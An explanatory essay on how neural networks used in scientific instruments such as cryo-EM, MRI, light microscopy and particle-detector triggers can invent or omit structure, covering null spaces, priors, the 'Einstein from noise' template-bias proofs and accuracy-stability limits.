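# Machine learning inside scientific instruments and the independence of measurement

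## How instruments turn raw signals into results, and where machine learning enters

Many modern scientific instruments record signals from which a computer calculates the result that scientists want. The computer calculates a molecule's structure from the faint shadows recorded by an electron microscope, a picture from the radio signals recorded by a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, and a list of particles from the electrical pulses of a particle detector's many sensors. Neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting many numerical weights to examples rather than from rules written by a person, now do a growing share of this calculation. They let laboratories work with shorter scans, weaker light and noisier data, but they can also introduce structures that the sample lacks or erase real ones.

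Scientists collect raw data from an object, reconstruct the object from those data, and use the reconstruction to make a claim about the world. In structural biology, the object might be a protein, the raw data a stack of grainy pictures, the reconstruction a three-dimensional map, and the claim that a drug fits into a certain pocket. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes the classical account of measurement, in which an instrument applies a fixed mapping, justified by physics and checked by calibration, and scientists draw their inferences afterwards. A trained network moves part of the inference into the instrument, so the instrument's output depends on training examples and design choices that the scientist using it often cannot inspect.

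### Working backwards from data

The step from object to raw data is standardly written as y = f(x) + e, where x is the object, y is the raw data, and e is noise, the random fluctuation added to the signal. The function f is the forward model, which uses known physics to predict the raw data a particular object would produce in the instrument without noise. Working back from y to x is called the inverse problem.

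If a kitchen scale weighs a mix of flour and sugar, the object x is two numbers, the grams of each. The forward model adds them, and the noise is the flicker in the last digit. A reading of 500 g could come from 300 g of flour and 200 g of sugar, or from 450 g and 50 g. Swapping ten grams of flour for ten of sugar does not change the total. Such swaps make up the null space, which is the set of changes to an object that leave the noiseless raw data unchanged. A more precise scale would measure the total more exactly but still not show how much of it is sugar.

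To get an answer, the cook needs either another kind of measurement or a prior, an assumption about likely objects made before the data arrive. The prior "recipes use twice as much flour as sugar" gives 333 g of flour and 167 g of sugar. If the bowl holds only flour, the 167 g of sugar is a hallucination, a realistic-looking feature that comes from the method's prior and is absent from the object. Someone can discover the mistake only by knowing the ground truth, the bowl's actual contents, from a source other than the method under test.

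Scientific images have the same problem with far more unknowns. Tachella and Davies (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, point out that infinitely many objects fit the measurements when the forward model has a null space. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, use "feasible set" for the realistic objects that fit a given measurement to within the noise. More of the result comes from the prior when that set is wider.

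Priors are much older than neural networks. A traditional method looks for the x that minimises ‖y − f(x)‖² + ρ(x). The first term penalises disagreement with the raw data, and the second penalises objects that the method's designer considers unlikely, such as images with many small jumps in brightness. That assumption is crude but visible in the formula. A learned prior captures much more of what real images look like, but its assumptions are not written down in any form a person can read. For accelerated MRI, Tachella and Davies cite an improvement of 6 decibels over one standard handwritten prior, which cuts the mean squared error to about a quarter.

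### Four instruments

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) finds the shapes of proteins and viruses. Researchers flash-freeze a solution of molecules in a thin film of ice and image it with a weak electron beam to limit damage to the molecules. In the resulting pictures, each molecule appears as a smudge, seen from an unknown direction. The signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the wanted signal relative to random fluctuation, can be as low as 0.11, as Zhou, Hu and colleagues report in *Review of Deep Learning Applications to Structural Proteomics* (2025). Software first finds the smudges and cuts them out, a step called particle picking. A high-resolution structure typically requires more than 100,000 of them, according to *CryoPromptSeg*, a paper on automated picking. In the next step, alignment, the software estimates the direction from which each smudge shows the molecule. Programs have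 traditionally done this by comparing the smudges with a reference shape, which can cause template bias, where a result is pulled towards the reference used to select or align noisy data. *CryoLVM* (2026) describes a newer neural network that predicts the direction straight from the noisy image.

Reconstruction then merges the aligned images into a density map, which *Connecting the dots* (2026), a review of model-building software, describes as a three-dimensional grid of values that approximates how the molecule scatters electrons. Map sharpening changes those values to increase contrast. DeepEMhancer, a widely cited sharpening network, was trained on pairs of raw maps and maps calculated from atomic models, so earlier protein models influence its output. In the last step, model building, software places atoms in the density. Some networks use only the density, while others also use structural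 templates. Knowledge of earlier proteins can therefore enter at any of the five steps, and it can enter twice. If a sharpening network has pushed a map towards protein-like shapes, a good fit between the map and a protein model is weaker evidence for the model than it appears.

In light microscopy, the raw data are photon counts for each pixel, often from fluorescent dyes that mark parts of a cell. Strong light bleaches the dyes and harms living cells, so biologists often have to work with few photons. In *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, Chanda, Rizzoli and Shaib (2026) survey the networks that compensate for this. One of the first, CARE, works with roughly 60 times fewer photons. A later system, DeepCAD-RT, removes noise during the acquisition itself, so restoration becomes part of the measurement. Denoising uncovers detail that reached the camera but was obscured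 by fluctuation, whereas super-resolution networks supply detail finer than the optics can pass. Chanda and colleagues see the central risk of super-resolution as producing an image sharper than the optical signal, the distribution of the dye or the labelling can support.

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to an image. Accelerated scans skip some of them to save time. The forward model is a Fourier transform, which splits the image into its frequencies, followed by a mask that deletes the skipped ones. Its null space consists of every pattern made only of skipped frequencies. Adding such a pattern to the image leaves the noiseless raw data unchanged. Many networks fill in the skipped frequencies in a loop. They calculate the raw data that the current image would have produced, compare these with the real data, correct the image accordingly,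 pass it through a trained stage that makes it more like the training images, and repeat. The comparison constrains only the measured frequencies. Bhadra and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, therefore separate errors in the measured part of an object from errors in its null-space part. For methods that enforce agreement with the data, they consider the null-space part critical to understanding the prior's effect.

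Particle detectors have the opposite problem, too much data. At the Large Hadron Collider, the proton accelerator near Geneva, collisions occur up to 30 million times a second and produce about a petabyte of data per second, according to the SMARTHEP Network's *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025). No experiment can store that much, so a system called a trigger first decides, within microseconds or seconds, which events to keep. At ATLAS and CMS, two of the four large experiments, the first stage of the trigger runs in dedicated electronics, uses coarse information from parts of the detector, and keeps about one collision in 400. The second stage runs in software and has access to the full detector. Small neural networks can now run in the first stage on reconfigurable chips, while larger ones help in the second stage and in event reconstruction,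 which turns sensor signals into particles with energies and directions. The same review warns that networks can fail in unforeseen ways on inputs unlike their training data. This risk is important for detectors built partly to find particles that no current theory predicts.

### What the network learns from

A network's prior depends on how it learned, and laboratories train in broadly three ways.

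With paired examples, developers collect raw data yᵢ and the corresponding true objects xᵢ, then adjust the network g to minimize the sum of ‖g(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖². CARE learned this way from noisy and clean images of the same specimens. Given enough examples and a flexible network, the output approaches the average of all objects that could have produced the data, weighted by how common they were in training, so the training collection acts as the prior. In the kitchen example, if half of the 500 g training bowls held 400 g of flour and 100 g of sugar, and the other half the reverse, the network outputs 250 g of each, a mixture that no bowl contained. In an image, such averaging appears as blur. A generative network, which draws one plausible object instead of the average, would output a realistic recipe, such as 400 g of flour and 100 g of sugar, but it would be badly wrong half the time.

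Paired training also needs true objects, so it works best where, as Tachella and Davies put it, the problem has essentially been solved already. Laboratories often make their "true" images with longer exposures or more radiation, which can change the imaging.

Denoising networks can be trained without clean images. Noise2Noise takes two noisy recordings, y₁ and y₂, of the same object x and trains a network g to predict the second from the first. The noise in y₂ averages to zero and is independent of the noise in y₁, so the network cannot predict it. On average, ‖g(y₁) − y₂‖² equals ‖g(y₁) − x‖² plus a constant, so the network that best predicts the second recording also comes closest to the true object. The cryo-EM program Topaz-Denoise was trained this way on separate frames of microscope movies. Noise2Void needs only one recording and predicts each pixel from its neighbours.

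The prior here is partly an assumption about the noise and partly the regularities of the laboratory's own data. It is often harmless for plain denoising, but it has two weaknesses. A method that relies on neighbouring pixels does worse on sparse signals, such as isolated bright points, because the surrounding pixels do not predict them. Raw data also contain no information about the null space, so a network trained on them alone can fill it with anything and still score perfectly. Developers therefore have to add further information or assumptions, such as scans that skip different frequencies each time, or the assumption that a shifted image is as plausible as the original.

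Simulations give developers as many pairs as they want, and the true object in each pair is known exactly. Particle physicists rely heavily on simulations. The prior is then the theory inside the simulator, with all its simplifications. For well-tested detector physics, this may be the best prior available. It becomes a problem when the simulator contains the theory that the measurement is supposed to test.

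### Invention and omission

A network can err by adding a structure that the object lacks (invention) or leaving out one that it has (omission). *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, shows an invention in a computed tomography (CT) scan. A network that enlarged a low-resolution image fourfold drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop. The mark of a metal implant is easy to recognise as a fault, but this error looked like ordinary anatomy, and only comparison with the full-resolution scan revealed it.

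Researchers disagree about which errors to call hallucinations. Kc and colleagues include both added and removed structures. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), in *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging*, reserve the word for added content and class a missed lesion as a general error. The narrower use is more practical here because added and missing structures call for different checks. Both differ from a simple loss of quality. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) excludes blur and missing texture from its definition of hallucination because they are not meaningful false content. An addition and an omission can also occur in the same spot. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) reports that the organisers of an MRI reconstruction contest found networks turning abnormal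 structures into seemingly normal ones, which both invents healthy tissue and omits disease.

A doctor who suspects that a feature in a scan was invented can order another scan, and a biologist can repeat an experiment, but nobody has a reason to look for an omission. If the laboratory has kept its raw data, another method may still recover what the first one dropped. A collision that the trigger has rejected can't be recovered, even with better software.

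### Whether the result could have come out otherwise

A measurement can refute a theory only if it could have come out otherwise. Suppose someone tests the theory that bakers always mix flour and sugar two to one, using the scale and the two-to-one prior. Every bowl will confirm the theory, including the bowl of pure flour. The same scale can still test a theory about the total weight. If that theory predicts 600 g and the display reads 500 g, the reading is evidence against it whatever the prior. A measurement is independent when its errors do not depend on the theory it is meant to test, so the same instrument can give an independent test of one theory and not of another.

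Dependence also varies in degree, which the likelihood ratio can express. This ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a theory is true than if it is false. Dependence becomes a pressing concern when the theory comes from an AI system, and Chanda and colleagues already describe systems that generate hypotheses and guide experiments. A model that proposes a protein's shape and a network that reconstructs the protein from microscope images may have been trained on the same database of earlier structures. If that database leads both to the same error, their agreement will look like confirmation. When can a measurement processed by AI still test a theory that AI produced?

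Mathematical proofs can establish limits that no amount of training will overcome. They cover the "Einstein from noise" effect, in which averaged noise comes to resemble a template, and how much incomplete data leave undetermined. Tests against ground truth in MRI, cryo-EM and light microscopy can measure how often these problems arise in laboratories, which the proofs cannot, but only for the kinds of object whose true form is known. Where it is unknown, researchers can change the training data, reprocess the same raw data and see which features stay. Features that change with the training came at least partly from the prior, but those that stay may still reflect an assumption common to all the versions.

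Triggers in use show how physicists guard against losing events they cannot recover. Disputed results show how a mistake got past experts and what exposed it, though a handful of disputes cannot give an error rate. Blind analysis, in which analysts fix their choices before seeing the result, blocks one way for an expected answer to get into the data. Hidden injection tests whether a search would detect a real signal by planting artificial ones whose number or identity the analysts do not know.

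## Mathematical proofs: how averaging pure noise reproduces a template

Scientists usually reduce noise by averaging. If a thousand pictures show the same molecule in the same position, the random fluctuations cancel and the molecule remains. Cryo-EM relies on this, but its software first has to find and align the molecules in pictures that are mostly noise. If it does this by comparing the pictures with a template, an image of what the scientist expects to see, the average of the aligned pictures can look like the template even if they contain no molecule. A plain average of the same pictures would correctly come out blank, so the resemblance comes from the alignment and not from missing data.

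The name "Einstein from noise" comes from a demonstration that Maxim Shatsky and colleagues published in 2009, with a photograph of Einstein as the template. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the structural biologist Helen Saibil, reprints their picture, in which a recognisable Einstein emerges from 1,000 images of white noise (random values with no relation between one pixel and the next). Fred Sigworth had already observed the effect in a 1998 paper, according to Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026) in *Einstein from Noise*. The name became more widely known when Henderson (2013) used it in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy*, a critique that was part of a dispute over the structure of an HIV protein.

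### Aligning noise with a template

Scientists have M images and believe that each contains a copy of a template t, shifted by an unknown amount and buried in noise. In fact image i is pure noise, nᵢ. It has d pixels, and each pixel is an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The scientists shift each image to match the template as well as possible, then average:

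rᵢ = the shift r that maximises ⟨nᵢ, Sᵣt⟩

a = (1/M) Σ S₋ᵣᵢ nᵢ

The operation Sᵣ shifts an image by r pixels, and pixels that fall off one end reappear at the other. The brackets ⟨ , ⟩ stand for correlation, which multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the products. So rᵢ marks the place in each noise image where the template happens to fit best, and a is the average of the noise images after each is shifted to line that place up with the template.

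The smallest case has two pixels, the template (1, 0) and noise with σ = 1. Aligning a noise image to this template means putting its larger value first, so (−0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.9, −0.5) and (0.3, −1.2) is unchanged. The larger of two independent standard Gaussian numbers averages 1/√π ≈ 0.564, and the smaller averages −0.564. The average of the aligned images therefore tends to (0.564, −0.564), with the bright pixel first, as in the template.

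With four pixels and the template (1, 0, 0, 0), alignment always puts the largest of the four noise values first, and that value averages 1.03. The four values together average zero, so the other three positions share −1.03 equally and the result tends to (1.03, −0.34, −0.34, −0.34). Subtracting the template's mean brightness from each of its pixels gives (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), and the averaged noise tends to exactly this pattern multiplied by 1.37.

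Averaging more images does not remove the bias. With 100 two-pixel images, the first value of the average typically lies within about 0.08 of 0.564, and with 10,000 images within about 0.008. The scatter shrinks as 1/√M for M images, but the value still converges to 0.564 instead of zero. A scientist who mistakes a stable result for a true one will become more confident in the wrong value as the images accumulate.

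The reason is easiest to see from the correlation between the average and the template:

⟨a, t⟩ = (1/M) Σ maxᵣ ⟨nᵢ, Sᵣt⟩

For any shift fixed in advance, the score ⟨nᵢ, Sᵣt⟩ averages zero. The largest of several such scores has a positive average, just as the highest of several dice averages more than 3.5. Because the procedure uses the same noise to choose the shift and to form the average, the result correlates positively with the template. Balanov and colleagues prove that this correlation stays positive for practically any noise with mean zero, Gaussian or not.

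If the template is a protein shape predicted by an AI system and the real signal is very weak, the average will resemble the prediction whether the prediction is right or wrong. The resemblance therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one and is little evidence that the prediction is right.

### Why the outline survives

A positive correlation could be weak, and it does not explain why people recognise Einstein's face. To explain this, Balanov and colleagues use the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). An edge forms where the crests and troughs of many waves line up to make a sudden step in brightness. If the magnitudes change but the phases don't, the waves still line up in the same places, so the contrast looks wrong but the edges and contours stay where they were.

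Alignment acts on the phases. In terms of waves, the score for a shift r is a sum over frequencies k:

Σ |Tₖ| |Nₖ| cos(2πkr/d + phase of Nₖ − phase of Tₖ)

Here Tₖ and Nₖ are the template's and the noise image's waves at frequency k. The cosine is largest when the shifted noise wave has the same phase as the template's wave. The best shift therefore tends to bring many noise waves close to the template's phases, especially at frequencies where the template is strong. Any single noise image still matches those phases poorly, but its phase errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they cancel in the average and leave the template's phases.

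For white Gaussian noise and an image of fixed size, Balanov and colleagues prove that each Fourier phase of the average converges to the template's phase as the number of noise images, M, grows. The mean squared error in each phase falls as 1/M. The Fourier magnitudes converge to positive values that need not be proportional to the template's. In their simulations with Einstein's portrait, which used between 200 and 5,000 noise images, the error fell at the predicted rate, and the portrait's strongest Fourier components appeared first.

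In very large images, the average can become a scaled copy of the whole template, including its magnitudes. If the template has unit length (its squared pixel values sum to one), the mean squared phase error approaches 1/(4M |Tₖ|² ln d), and the magnitudes approach σ√(2 ln d) |Tₖ|. The logarithm appears because alignment picks the best of d shifts, and the largest of d Gaussian numbers grows roughly as √(2 ln d). Going from 100 pixels to 10,000 raises this factor by only 41 per cent.

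The result requires a template that no longer resembles itself after a small shift and whose strength is spread over many frequencies. A single bright pixel is the extreme example, so the four-pixel average copied its template very well. A smooth portrait meets these conditions less closely, so the average reproduces its outline better than its shading.

Real noise is seldom white and Gaussian. The phases also converge for Gaussian noise in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on their distance around the circle, and, in large images, for non-Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Outside these cases, they may not converge. When Balanov and colleagues simulated non-Gaussian noise in signals of eight pixels, the phase errors eventually stopped falling, but with 1,024 pixels they fell as 1/M. Cryo-EM researchers usually model their noise as Gaussian and weaker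 at high frequencies. Balanov and colleagues expect similar convergence with such noise, but their proofs cover shifts around a circle, whereas cryo-EM software also has to estimate rotations in three dimensions.

A wave that the template lacks does not affect the score used to choose the shift, so noise at that frequency still cancels. Balanov and colleagues therefore recommend smooth templates with the high frequencies removed. Fine detail in the average then cannot have come from the template, at least after a single pass.

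Cryo-EM programs make many passes over the images, and each average becomes the template for the next pass. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to these repeated passes, using a method that weights every possible shift instead of choosing the best one. According to Balanov and colleagues, that work suggests processing the images in small batches to reduce the risk of reproducing the template from noise.

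### Choosing which patches to keep

Particle picking, which comes before alignment, can also reproduce a template from noise, but it does so by selecting patches of noise rather than shifting them. A template-based picker slides the template across a micrograph, the microscope's full image, and calculates a score for each patch. It keeps the patches that score above a threshold T. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026), in *Structure from Noise*, analyse this selection as a separate source of bias.

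If the template has unit length and the white noise has σ = 1, the score of a pure-noise patch is a standard Gaussian variable. If the picker keeps only patches that score above three standard deviations, about one noise patch in 740 gets through. The mean score of those patches is the height of the bell curve at 3 divided by the area beyond 3, or 0.00443/0.00135 ≈ 3.28. The part of a white-noise patch that does not resemble the template is independent of the score, so it still averages to zero. The average of the accepted patches therefore approaches 3.28 times the template, with the right magnitudes as well as the right phases, even though no patch contains a particle.

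With a stricter threshold, the picker accepts fewer false particles, but those it accepts look more like the template on average. At four standard deviations, only about one noise patch in 32,000 gets through, and the mean score of the accepted patches rises to 4.23.

Real pickers use many templates, usually views of one molecule from different directions. The software then sorts the accepted patches into classes and averages each class. Balanov and colleagues prove that for pure white noise, as the number of patches and then the threshold T increase, each class average divided by T converges to its template. If neighbouring pixels are correlated, the averages converge to distorted templates, and the noise determines the distortion. In three dimensions, under stricter assumptions, a reconstruction from the accepted patches converges to a rotated copy of the template molecule. With M accepted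 patches of d pixels each, the mean squared distance from this limit is at most C₁d/M + C₂/T², where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Reproducing the template therefore takes fewer patches when the patches are small.

The effect also appeared in RELION, a standard cryo-EM program. From 1,000 simulated micrographs of pure noise, a template picker extracted 200,000 patches. RELION then sorted them into classes from a random starting point, without access to the template. The class averages still resembled the template molecule, which was a malaria parasite's ribosome in one run and the enzyme beta-galactosidase in another. A laboratory that avoids templates in classification and reconstruction can therefore still introduce one when it selects patches.

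Because pure noise is an extreme case, Balanov and colleagues also simulated micrographs that each contained 200 real images of beta-galactosidase, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1/25. The picker extracted about 350 patches per micrograph, so at least 150 of them were not true particles. With beta-galactosidase as the template, the final map's correlation with the true structure was 0.69. With the unrelated ribosome as the template, it fell to 0.59 and the map became a hybrid of the two molecules. Part of the 0.69 may also come from the template rather than the particles, because the correct template pulls the noise towards the right structure. An experimenter would probably notice a ribosome in a map of a much smaller enzyme. Balanov and colleagues consider a wrong template that closely resembles the real molecule more dangerous, because its traces are harder to spot.

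### Rotations and weak signals

Molecules in ice are rotated as well as shifted, and the microscope records flat projections of them. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) studies a simplified version of this problem, in which a cloud of m numbered points in space represents the molecule. Each observation records a rotated copy of the cloud, possibly flattened to two dimensions, with noise in every coordinate. The software rotates each observation to fit a template cloud as closely as possible, a step called Procrustes alignment, and then averages the rotated observations.

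When the observations are pure Gaussian noise, the average converges to the template stretched or squeezed along its own principal axes. In matrix terms, it has the template's singular vectors but not necessarily its singular values. If the template extends equally far along all its axes, the average converges to a scaled copy of it. The average retains the template's singular vectors just as it retains the template's phases in the case of shifted images.

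Yin and Ling also estimate how many observations it takes for the template to stand out from the random scatter. When the number of dimensions is fixed and the template has many points, a number of observations proportional to m is enough. In their simulation, a template of 4,000 points shaped like Mickey Mouse's head became visible after about 10,000 observations of pure noise, even when each observation lacked one of the three dimensions. Cryo-EM reconstructions typically use far more images than that, but the two problems differ too much to apply the estimate directly.

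Their result on weak signals matters more in practice, since few experiments record nothing at all. If a real object is present with strength η and the scientists know each rotation, the object appears in the average in proportion to η. When they have to fit the rotations to a template, the average differs from the pure-noise result only in proportion to η², provided the template is not too flat (its rank must be at least the number of dimensions observed). Reducing a weak signal to a tenth of its strength thus reduces its visible effect to about a hundredth. The proof uses a symmetry. If every coordinate of an observation changes sign, the best-fitting rotation (the model also allows reflections) changes sign too, so the aligned observation stays the same. Positive and negative η therefore give the same average, which rules out a term proportional to η.

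The two-pixel example behaves similarly. Suppose a real signal of 0.1 is added to one of the two pixels, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Someone who knew which pixel held the signal could align the images correctly and would find an average difference of 0.1 between the pixels, all of it due to the signal. Aligning the images by the larger value instead gives a difference of 1.131, compared with 1.128 for pure noise. The signal hardly affects this result, and averaging more images only makes the estimate of 1.131 more precise.

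Yin and Ling note that their model simplifies cryo-EM. It assumes that the matching between points is already known, allows mirror images, which rotating a real molecule cannot produce, and omits the microscope's optics. The model isolates one mechanism and cannot predict how biased a given protein map is. They also mention other researchers' experiments, in which averaging over many plausible orientations, weighted by their probability, reduced the template's imprint. This fits the explanation, because such an average depends less on the one orientation that happens to match the noise best.

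### From templates to trained networks

These theorems all concern an explicit template. A trained network has none, but the selection argument still applies to any method that scores patches and accepts those above a threshold. Noise patches that happen to contain features that raise the network's score will be over-represented among those it accepts, and averaging them can reveal what they have in common.

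Balanov and colleagues looked for this effect in Topaz, a widely used neural-network picker. They first ran the network, as supplied by its developers, on micrographs of pure noise. The patches it accepted averaged to a faint round blob in the centre, while patches chosen at random averaged to a blank. Reconstructions from two separate halves of the noise agreed with each other, so the agreement that half-map checks rely on may not be evidence of a real structure. The test accepted patches to which Topaz gave at least a 25 per cent chance of being a particle, a more permissive threshold than the usual default of 50 per cent. Balanov and colleagues say that users often lower the threshold for very noisy data.

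A generic blob is much less specific than a particular molecule, so the researchers then retrained the network. One copy was trained on simulated images of beta-galactosidase and another on images of the malaria ribosome, and both picked particles from micrographs that contained only beta-galactosidase. The ribosome-trained network's picks produced class averages and a map with ribosome-like features. The map's correlation with the true structure was 0.08, compared with 0.24 for the network trained on the right molecule. Even 0.24 is far below the 0.69 achieved with the matched template, and each network was retrained on only 20 micrographs. The test shows that training examples can act like a template, but it provides little evidence of how strongly they do so in a well-trained picker.

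The exact results do not carry over to neural-network pickers. Convergence of the phases, the 1/M rate and the limit of 3.28 times the template all depend on scoring by correlation with a fixed image. A network's score depends on the pixels in a far more complicated way, and researchers have no formula for the average of the noise it accepts. Balanov and colleagues leave a theory of such pickers to future work. A similar gap exists for networks that predict a molecule's orientation directly from its noisy image. Their predictions can depend on the same noise that the software later averages, so the condition for bias may hold, but the proofs do not establish which shape would emerge.

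The remedies are also harder to apply to a network. A scientist who suspects a template can look at it, blur it or replace it, and compare the results. In a network, the equivalent of a template is spread across the weights and training examples, and blurring it would mean retraining the network. Scientists can still feed the network simulated noise, as the Topaz test did, and any structure in the average must then come from the processing.

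## Mathematical proofs: why incomplete data leave a network to guess

Template bias requires noise, but a network can produce false structure even from noiseless data if the data are incomplete. For example, a two-pixel camera might record only the sum of the two pixels' brightness. If the object has brightness 5 in each pixel, or (5, 5), the camera records 10. A network trained only on images in which a bright spot filled one pixel and left the other dark would then reconstruct the object as (10, 0).

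A scientist who checks this result against the raw data by applying the forward model gets 10 + 0 = 10, a perfect fit. Yet the reconstruction is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.07 away from the object, the same distance as a completely dark image.

The error is (5, −5). Its two values sum to zero, so it lies in the null space, like the swap of flour for sugar on the kitchen scale. Comparing against the raw data can rule out (10, 3) but not (10, 0).

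Building the comparison into the reconstruction, as many MRI networks do, doesn't help either. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* traces how false detail enters diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. Like those MRI networks, they alternate between a prior step and a data step. For the two-pixel camera, the data step can only raise or lower both pixels together. If the prior step moves the image from (5, 5) to (7, 3), the sum is still 10, so the data step doesn't correct the change.

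The same paper proposes a more cautious version of the step that applies the prior, which first checks how the model behaves at a slightly displaced image. In blind comparisons on photographs of faces with a large square missing, human judges preferred the modified method 91.9 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The modification can make the filling-in more stable, but the content of the square still comes from the prior.

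### Measured error and null-space error

If the forward model is linear, a matrix H can represent it, and any image x splits in exactly one way into a part that the instrument measures and a part in the null space:

x = H⁺Hx + (x − H⁺Hx)

H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which turns noiseless raw data into the smallest image that fits them. For the two-pixel camera, it divides the sum equally, so a reading of 10 becomes (5, 5). The network's output, (10, 0), splits into a measured part, (5, 5), and a null-space part, (5, −5). The true object, (5, 5), has the same measured part, but its null-space part is (0, 0).

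Bhadra and colleagues use this split to draw two "hallucination maps" in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*. The measured-space map is the measured part of the output minus H⁺y, the image calculated directly from the raw data y. It is blank for the camera, and it can be calculated without knowing the object. The null-space map is the output's null-space part minus the object's, which is (5, −5) here. This map shows the error, but you need the ground truth to calculate it. Real instruments also respond very faintly to some patterns, so Bhadra and colleagues let the user count a pattern as null if noise would make its recovery unstable.

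The null-space map is blank wherever the output has no null-space part. Suppose the object is (10, 0) and a method without any prior returns (5, 5). The error is again 7.07, but the map is blank because the method added no null-space part. The map therefore cannot be a general check for omissions.

To test the maps, Bhadra and colleagues simulated MRI scans that kept one in three lines of frequency data. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, on 2,500 images of adult brains and tested it on 69 images of adults and 69 of children. They compared it with two methods that need no training images. One uses a handwritten prior that disfavors many small jumps in brightness, and the other fits an untrained network to each scan separately. The scores below are medians of the structural similarity index within the regions that the null-space maps flagged. A score of 1 means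 identical to the true image.

| Method | Adult brains | Children's brains |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on adults | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Handwritten prior | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Untrained network | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Both methods without training data did slightly better on the children's images, so those images were not harder in general. Only the trained network got worse, and in one example it produced distinct false structures that the other two methods did not. Besides the difference in age, the children's images came from different scanners and from a study of epilepsy surgery, so the test shows the effect of moving away from the training data but not which difference mattered.

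The maps also helped to separate the causes of false structures. One appeared in the output of all three methods and in the ordinary error map, but not in the null-space map. It came from simulated noise in the scanner's signal, and a better prior would not have removed it.

### Accuracy and stability

Few instruments miss a pattern completely. Suppose the two-pixel camera gains a second reading, equal to one hundredth of the difference between the pixels. The object (10, 0) now produces the readings 10 and 0.1, and the object (5, 5) produces 10 and 0. A network can tell them apart, but only by amplifying a difference of 0.1 in the readings about 71 times, to a difference of 7.07 in the image. If the noise in the second reading can reach 0.1, the same network will sometimes reconstruct one object as the other.

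*The troublesome kernel* (2020), by Nina Gottschling and colleagues, generalized this trade-off between accuracy and stability ("kernel" is another word for null space). Suppose two objects x and x′ have raw data that differ by only a small amount δ, and a method reconstructs both to within η. By the triangle inequality, its two outputs are at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart. A change of size δ in the data can therefore move the output by nearly the whole distance between the objects, and attacks on MRI networks are searches for such changes. A method that avoids the instability by ignoring the second reading must give the same answer for (10, 0) and (5, 5), so its error on at least one of them is 3.54 or more.

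This connects two complaints about trained networks that can seem unrelated: that they are sensitive to tiny disturbances and that they produce false details. A developer who removes the sensitivity without improving the instrument may only replace it with a stable error. According to a summary by Iagaru and colleagues, the peer-reviewed 2025 version includes theorems showing that a method that is too accurate on particular objects hallucinates on others with high probability.

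### Feasible sets and transferred details

Iagaru and colleagues extended this work in 2026 to include nonlinear forward models. They assume that the forward model f is continuous, that the noise adds to the signal and stays below a bound ε, and that the object belongs to a bounded "model set" of realistic objects. They assume nothing about how common each object is. The noise bound is a simplification because Gaussian noise has no maximum, so a user has to choose a cut-off.

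The diameter of a feasible set is the largest distance between any two realistic objects that fit the reading to within ε. If the model set for the original two-pixel camera contains all non-negative pairs up to some maximum brightness, and the noise is negligible, the feasible set for a reading of 10 runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so its diameter is √200 ≈ 14.14. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter of the feasible set across all possible readings.

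An earlier theorem by Gottschling and colleagues shows that no method can have a worst-case error smaller than half the kernel size. For a reading of 10, the possibilities (10, 0) and (0, 10) are 14.14 apart, so any single answer is at least 7.07 from at least one of them. The answer (5, 5) achieves this minimum, while (10, 0) looks sharper but risks an error of 14.14.

The theory then defines hallucination as "detail transfer". A method transfers a false detail d of size η onto an object x, for a given set of noise values, if three things hold:

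- The object with the detail, x + d, belongs to the model set, so it looks realistic.
- For every one of those noise values, all the method's outputs from the data of x lie within η of x + d, and at least one of them lies η or more from the real x.
- For at least one of those noise values, x + d is itself among the outputs.

Most of the theorems also require the method to be consistent, meaning that its outputs reproduce the raw data to within the noise, and its outputs to be realistic, meaning that they stay in the model set. Developers usually want both properties. A consistent method can transfer only details that cause almost no change in the instrument's reading, with ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε. For the two-pixel camera, the detail (5, −5) does not change the reading.

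The central theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions, for η up to half the size of the detail. A consistent, realistic method transfers d onto x if and only if it reconstructs the other object, x + d, exactly for at least one noise value and to within η for all the noise values concerned, after a shift that makes the two objects' data equal. The method receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must return the same result. The network that reconstructs (10, 0) perfectly from a reading of 10 must fail on (5, 5), which gives the same reading.

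Developers can therefore test a method for hallucination without knowing the ground truth behind a new scan. They need a known object that the method reconstructs accurately and a second realistic object that produces almost the same raw data. If both exist, the method will fail whenever the second object is the one being scanned and the noise falls in the relevant range.

There is also an upper bound on the size of a detail that a consistent, realistic method can transfer. For a single reading, the bound is the diameter of the feasible set, and over all readings it is the kernel size. For a reading of 10, such a method might turn (0, 10) into (10, 0), but it could never be wrong by 20.

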